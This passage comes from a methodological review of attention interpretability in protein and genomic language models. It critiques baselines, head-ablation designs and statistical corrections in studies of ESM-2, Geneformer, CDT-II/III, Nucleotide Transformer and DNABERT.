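The relevant measure is the average loss at binding sites minus the average loss at comparable non-sites. The non-sites have to match the binding sites in residue type, as in the null models. If disabling head 11-6 made the model worse at predicting cysteine everywhere, predictions at cysteine-rich sites would worsen more than average even if the head had no role specific to binding.

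Measuring predictions at the sites may also miss an effect. Under Vig and colleagues' explanation, attention to a site helps the model predict residues elsewhere in the chain. A more direct test would hide residues outside the sites, block only the head's attention to sites, and measure the loss on the hidden residues. It would then compare that loss with the loss from blocking an equal amount of attention to matched non-sites.

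In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) did this kind of experiment on a simpler prediction, that a protein starts with methionine. They studied the smallest ESM-2 model, which has six layers and 8 million parameters. To find out how it makes this prediction, they hid the first residue and set the output of individual components at that position to zero.

Jedryszek and Crook found that removing all the attention in layer 6 stopped the model from predicting methionine in 91% of sequences. Removing only the eighth head of that layer did so in about 65%, while removing any other head in the layer had almost no effect. The eighth head attends almost exclusively to the marker at the start of the sequence. Blocking only its attention to that marker had nearly the same effect as removing the whole head, so the head affects the prediction mainly through that attention.

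Even so, Jedryszek and Crook conclude that the head supplies methionine as a default answer for the first position, which other parts of the model can override. The head doesn't recognise methionine from biological evidence. The model predicted it in most of 500 proteins that begin with another amino acid, and in 57 of 63 varied test sequences, including shuffled proteins and random strings. A causal test can therefore show that a head matters for a prediction without showing what the head has learned.

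Excluding the special markers, as Vig and colleagues do, would discard almost all of this head's attention. The head might then have too few arcs to receive a score, even though it is the most important head in its layer for this prediction. A low attention-focus score doesn't mean a head is unimportant.

The experiment also shows why the effect of disabling one head can be hard to interpret. When Jedryszek and Crook disabled every attention head except the eighth in layer 6, the model predicted methionine in 5% of sequences. With only a head from layer 1 active, the figure was 50%, and with both it was 100%, because the earlier head helps build the query that the later one uses. Other early heads had overlapping functions. If disabling head 11-6 had no effect on predictions around binding sites, another head might have compensated, and if the effect was large, head 11-6 might only be passing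 on what earlier layers had computed.

Setting a head's output to zero can also disrupt later layers. Replacing the output with its average over many proteins usually disrupts them less. The researcher should disable other heads in the same way, as Huang did in GPT-2, to check that the loss is larger than it would be for almost any head.

Jedryszek and Crook didn't examine binding sites, and Vig and colleagues didn't disable any heads. For head 11-6, the most informative experiment would compare cysteines that bind a ligand with equally conserved cysteines that don't. If blocking the head's attention to the binding cysteines harmed predictions clearly more than blocking its attention to the others, a general preference for cysteine couldn't fully explain the head's role at binding sites.

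## Which baselines do later studies of biological attention use?

Later studies compare attention with baselines ranging from random stretches of DNA to the same model before fine-tuning. Attention usually beats the baseline, but most of these baselines leave a simpler explanation untested. Kendiukhov tested simple explanations for attention in models of gene activity and found that attention added nothing to them.

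Six of the seven studies below concern DNA or gene activity. *Central Dogma Transformer II* (Ota, 2026) describes CDT-II, a model that combines the DNA around a gene with the gene activity of a cell. *Central Dogma Transformer III* (Ota, 2026) adds proteins to that model. *Nucleotide Transformer* introduces a family of DNA language models and reports that they learned to focus attention on key genomic elements. Nature Methods' *Peer Review File* contains the reviewers' comments on that paper and the replies. *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models* covers three models, including Nucleotide Transformer and an earlier DNA model, DNABERT. *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae* applies DNABERT and its successor, DNABERT-2, to the places where yeast cells start copying their DNA.

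In the seventh study, *Interpretable prediction of nucleic acid-binding proteins using a protein language model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ESM-2 to recognise proteins that bind DNA or RNA.

| Study | Labels or outcome | Baseline, test and correction | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ota, CDT-II | Regulatory marks near 5 genes; CTCF sites near 28 | Circular shifts and random bins; Bonferroni for 25 tests | Attention favours regulatory DNA, for reasons that may predate the model's own training |
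| Ota, CDT-III | CTCF sites near 27 genes; contacts between stretches of DNA | Random bins; 1,000 permutations | The same preference, with weak evidence on contacts |
| Kendiukhov | Genes that respond when another gene is silenced | Properties of single genes, correlation, matched genes; Benjamini–Hochberg over 95 p-values | Attention adds nothing to the properties of single genes |
| *Nucleotide Transformer* | Enhancers, promoters and other elements | A significance test for each head | Some heads favour these elements; the high percentages are hard to interpret |
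| *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models* | Biological annotations; task performance | Random initialisation; uninformative heads in the same layers | Pre-training creates the associations, and the associated heads matter for the task |
| *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae* | Replication origins | A second model fine-tuned on the same data, compared by eye | The attention pattern depends on the model |
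| Kim and colleagues | Domains that bind DNA or RNA | Domains from predicted non-binders (Mann–Whitney test); ESM-2 before fine-tuning | The preference was there before fine-tuning |

### Regulatory DNA in CDT-II

CDT-II predicts how the activity of 2,361 genes changes when an experiment silences one gene. Its DNA input covers about 115,000 bases around the silenced gene, split into 896 bins of 128 bases each. In one layer, every gene attends to these bins. Ota compared this attention with marks from ENCODE, a public catalogue of functional DNA, for five silenced genes left out of training.

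For each gene, Ota took the 10% of bins with the most attention and tested their overlap with five kinds of mark, including binding sites for CTCF, a protein that helps fold DNA into loops. Of the 25 combinations of gene and mark, 24 were testable, and 23 of those showed enrichment at p < 0.001, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.002 (0.05/25).

Those p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which treats the bins as independent even though attention and regulatory marks often extend over several neighbouring bins. Ota therefore added 1,000 circular permutations and reports that the enrichment persisted. A window of 896 bins has only 895 different shifts, so this test can't give a p-value below about 0.001, which is just low enough to pass the corrected threshold.

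A second analysis covers CTCF sites near 28 genes. On average, the top bins contained 7.67 times as many sites as expected by chance. Ota compared this figure with random sets of bins, which ignore clustering, but clustering can't explain so large an effect. The top 10% of bins can at most contain every site, so the enrichment for one gene must lie between 0 and 10. If its mean under chance is 1, its standard deviation can't exceed 3, however clustered the sites are. For the average of 28 independent genes, the observed value is then at least

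$$\frac{7.67 - 1}{3/\sqrt{28}} \approx 11.8$$

standard deviations above chance.

A model could also pass both permutation tests by attending to the middle of the window, because each window is centred on the start of the silenced gene, where several regulatory marks are common. Comparing each gene's attention with the marks from another gene's window would test this. Attention to the middle probably explains less of the CTCF result, because the central 10% of bins cover only about 11,000 bases and CTCF sites can lie anywhere in the window.

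### Inputs from a model trained on regulatory data

CDT-II's input for each bin is not the DNA sequence itself but a vector from Enformer, a model that other researchers had trained to predict regulatory marks from DNA. Ota acknowledges that these vectors already encode the positions of regulatory elements, but argues that the layers trained afterwards transform them substantially. Random layers would transform them too, so this argument doesn't show that the later training produced the enrichment.

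The most informative control would keep Enformer's vectors and randomise every layer trained afterwards. Ota reports no such run. A network like that could well show enrichment, because bins with regulatory marks probably have unusual vectors and averaging over heads favours unusual bins. Suppose one random head gives such a bin a score of 1 and another gives it −1, while an ordinary bin gets 0 from both. After softmax, the unusual bin's average weight, relative to the ordinary bin's, is roughly

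$$\frac{e^{1} + e^{-1}}{2} \approx 1.54$$

Smaller scores would shrink the advantage, but Ota's statistic uses only the ranking of the bins, so even a tiny advantage would affect the result. If the randomised network had an average enrichment of 6, Enformer would account for most of the 7.67, whereas an average close to 1 would mean that the later training produced the enrichment.

Ota first trained a larger version of the model on 9,335 genes. That version predicted poorly and had nearly uniform attention. If it used the same Enformer vectors, its CTCF enrichment could be an easier check that gives a first idea of how much the inputs contribute.

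### A 30% gain that depends on the starting figure

Ota reports that training CDT-III to predict proteins as well as gene activity raised CTCF enrichment by 30%, from 6.6 in CDT-II to 8.59. The CDT-II paper reports 7.67 for CDT-II, which would make the gain 12%. CDT-II also predicts gene activity slightly less accurately in the later paper, so 6.6 and 7.67 probably come from different training runs or from different points in one run.

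If so, two versions of CDT-II differ by about 1.1 in enrichment, more than half of the claimed gain of 2. To show that the protein data caused the improvement, one could train several copies of CDT-II with and without that data, all for the same length of time. The permutation test can't show this because it compares CDT-III with random bins, not with other trained models.

CDT-III's attention was also compared with Hi-C, an experiment that measures how often two stretches of DNA touch. The 20 bins with the most attention touched the start of the gene 1.30 times as often as 20 random bins (p = 0.020). Only 16 of 25 genes had a ratio above 1, and at least 16 would do so about 11% of the time if each gene had an even chance. Random bins are also a weak baseline, because neighbouring stretches of DNA touch more often than distant ones. A model that attended to bins near the gene for any reason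 would beat them. Random bins at the same distances from the gene would be a fairer comparison.

### Properties of single genes explain what attention predicts

Kendiukhov's comparison of attention with correlation in Geneformer also included simpler baselines. Each method is scored on how often it ranks a gene that responds when another gene is silenced above one that doesn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. The simplest baseline ignores which gene was silenced and ranks all the others by how much their activity varies between cells.

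| Predictor | Leukaemia cells (K562) | Retinal cells (RPE1) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the other gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Variance, mean and dropout rate together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The dropout rate is the share of cells in which the measurement detects no activity for a gene. In retinal cells, attention clearly does better than correlation, so researchers who used correlation as their only baseline could have concluded that Geneformer had learned about regulation. But in both kinds of cell, attention does worse than variance and doesn't improve the combined prediction. The leukaemia test used 559,720 pairs of genes, so it would almost certainly have detected an improvement as small as 0.005.

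Variance probably predicts so well because some genes respond to many different disturbances. If a head attends to those genes whichever gene is silenced, its attention will seem to reflect specific links between genes. Similarly, a head in a protein model that attends to every cysteine will appear to detect binding sites.

Kendiukhov also matched each responding gene with five others of similar mean, variance and dropout rate. This resembles the composition-matched null for proteins, but matches on expression instead of amino-acid type. With matching, attention's score fell to 0.609 in leukaemia cells and 0.568 in retinal cells. Some signal remained, but attention still added nothing to a model that already included the single-gene properties.

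Another baseline randomly rearranges the links in TRRUST, a database of known links between regulator genes and their targets, while keeping the number of links for each gene. Attention scored 0.66 on the real links and 0.63 on the rearranged ones, so most of its apparent ability to detect regulation comes from how many links each gene has.

How much of the TRRUST signal remains depends on what the analysis controls for. After Kendiukhov controlled for the correlation between each pair of genes, 97% of the association remained. Controlling for each gene's own expression left only about 24% of the above-chance signal. The two analyses use different measures, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The paper's title says that attention captures co-expression, but these results suggest that single-gene properties are the bigger confound, as Kendiukhov acknowledges in the supplement.

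The Benjamini–Hochberg correction covered 95 p-values from the whole project, and 63 remained significant. The correction matters little to the central conclusion, which is based on the absence of any useful improvement.

This finding also casts doubt on another CDT-II result. Ota took the 100 genes that GFI1B, a regulator gene, attends to most and compared them with the 100 genes whose activity changed most when an experiment silenced GFI1B. The lists shared 28 genes, 6.6 times the number expected by chance. But Ota measured change as the mean absolute change across cells, which will be large for any gene whose activity varies a lot, even if GFI1B doesn't affect it. The 100 most variable genes would therefore be a better baseline than random genes. Ota could also compare the genes GFI1B attends to most with those that changed most when the experiment silenced CD52. A similar overlap would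 mean that the result isn't specific to GFI1B.

### Two studies that disabled heads and disagree

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they recover the links in TRRUST, then disabled the best ones. Disabling the top 50 left the score at 0.701, not significantly below the original 0.704. Disabling 20 random heads lowered the score significantly, to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

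The experiment's design offers another explanation. After disabling the heads, Kendiukhov scored the model's attention again rather than its predictions. The original score of 0.704 matches the score of layer 13. If all the scores come from that layer, disabling anything later can't affect them, because information only moves forward through the network. This would explain why the score stayed at exactly 0.704 when every head in layer 14 was disabled. It would also explain why the score didn't change when the feed-forward blocks in layers 13 to 15 were disabled, since these blocks come after attention in each layer. Disabling the feed-forward block in layer 8 did lower the score.

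The ranking probably favours late heads too, since attention recovers TRRUST links best in layer 15. A random set contains more heads from early layers, and those heads can change the attention in layer 13. The experiment may therefore have compared late heads with early ones. The top-ranked heads do affect the model's output, since disabling them changed it 23 times as much as disabling the same number of random heads.

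*Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models* reports the opposite result. Heads with strong links to biological annotations mattered more for task performance than uninformative heads in the same layers. Because the control heads came from the same layers, differences between early and late heads can't explain this result. Task performance is also a more direct measure of whether the model uses a head. Both results could be correct, since the models and tasks differ from Kendiukhov's, but this design gives better evidence of how much a head matters.

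That study also follows heads from random initialisation through pre-training to fine-tuning. It reports that the biological associations appear during pre-training and shift during fine-tuning. Tracking heads this way doesn't replace a test of the best head against many random networks.

### Attention shares that reach 100%

A reviewer raised two objections to Nucleotide Transformer's attention percentages. One was that although the highest share of attention on enhancers (stretches of DNA that increase gene activity) reached 100% in some layers, this might not mean much, because every kind of element seemed to reach 100% somewhere. The developers replied that only enhancers, promoters, binding sites for regulatory proteins, and 3′UTRs (the untranslated ends of genes) did.

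That reply only narrows the objection. If the share counts only weights above a threshold, as in the formula under review, a head with a single strong weight scores 100% if that weight lands in an enhancer. A head that always attends to one position would also score 100% if every test sequence had an enhancer there. The number and positions of the strong weights would help distinguish these cases from a real preference.

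The reviewer also objected to the significance test and saw no need for a p-value, because with such a large sample "any threshold can be significant". The developers kept the test because they thought it helped identify heads that attend to genomic elements. The reviewer was right that significance is weak evidence here, as it is for protein heads with many arcs.

Other evidence in the developers' replies is more convincing because it doesn't depend on attention. They compared the probabilities the model gives to pieces of DNA with results from a laboratory experiment that mutated positions in and around one exon of the gene MST1R and measured how the cell then processed the RNA. The correlation was 0.44. These measurements weren't in the pre-training data, so the result suggests that the model learned something about which positions matter. However, the experiment covers only one exon,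 and the correlation doesn't show which heads are involved.

### The same peaks before fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector. They then averaged the results over all heads and layers and subtracted a smooth curve to remove a build-up of attention near the marker at the start of each sequence.

They compared the scores of the ten most common kinds of domain in predicted binders with those of the ten most common in predicted non-binders. A domain is a section of a protein that folds as a unit. Scores were higher in the binders, with p = 0.011 for DNA and p = 0.017 for RNA. Both p-values are below 0.025, the Bonferroni threshold for two tests.

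The difference could still come from the kinds of domain in each group. Common domains in the DNA-binding group include C2H2 zinc fingers, named after their two cysteines and two histidines. These four residues make up 14% of a finger of about 28 residues, while cysteine and histidine together make up 4% of residues in Vig and colleagues' data. The non-binding group has many domains from cell-surface receptors and immune proteins. If ESM-2 attends strongly to cysteine and histidine, zinc fingers will score highly whether or not the model detects DNA binding.

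A comparison within proteins would be more informative, since many DNA-binding proteins also contain domains with other functions that could serve as controls. If attention were higher in all domains than in the loose segments between them, the binding domains would not stand out from these controls.

Kim and colleagues' most useful baseline is ESM-2 before fine-tuning. In their four example proteins, its attention peaked at nearly the same places as the fine-tuned model's, so they conclude that the preference for those places comes from pre-training. Without this comparison, readers could easily have attributed the preference to fine-tuning on DNA- and RNA-binding proteins. Testing whether pre-training was necessary would require a random-weight ESM-2 with the same processing. Even that model might show some peaks because of the composition of zinc fingers.

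Comparing attention across trained models can also show how far a pattern generalises. In *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae*, DNABERT and DNABERT-2 had different attention patterns for the same DNA sequence, although both were trained on the same data and classified the sequence correctly. DNABERT-2 had no clear regions of high attention, so a method that used such regions to find short DNA patterns didn't work for it.

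One possible reason is how the models divide DNA. According to *Transformer models in genomics*, DNABERT uses overlapping pieces of six bases, while DNABERT-2 uses byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent combinations of letters. The models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. The comparison does show that a model can classify a sequence correctly even if its attention is hard for a biologist to interpret.

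### Averaging over heads

Several of these studies do not search for a best head, so their results need no correction for the number of heads. Kim and colleagues average over every head and layer, the replication-origin study combines the heads of the last layer, and CDT-II's attention to DNA forms a single matrix.

However, averaging across heads can hide a specialised head. If one of eight heads puts 48% of its attention on binding sites and the other seven put 5% each, the average is about 10%. A low average is therefore weak evidence that no head focuses on the sites.

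In this small sample, studies rarely use random-weight models as a baseline for attention, even when one is available. For example, Nucleotide Transformer's developers fine-tuned a randomly initialised network to show that pre-training improves predictions. The attention of that network before fine-tuning could have provided a baseline for their attention percentages. The comparison that changed a conclusion most used the variance of each gene, which takes even less computation because it doesn't require a neural network.
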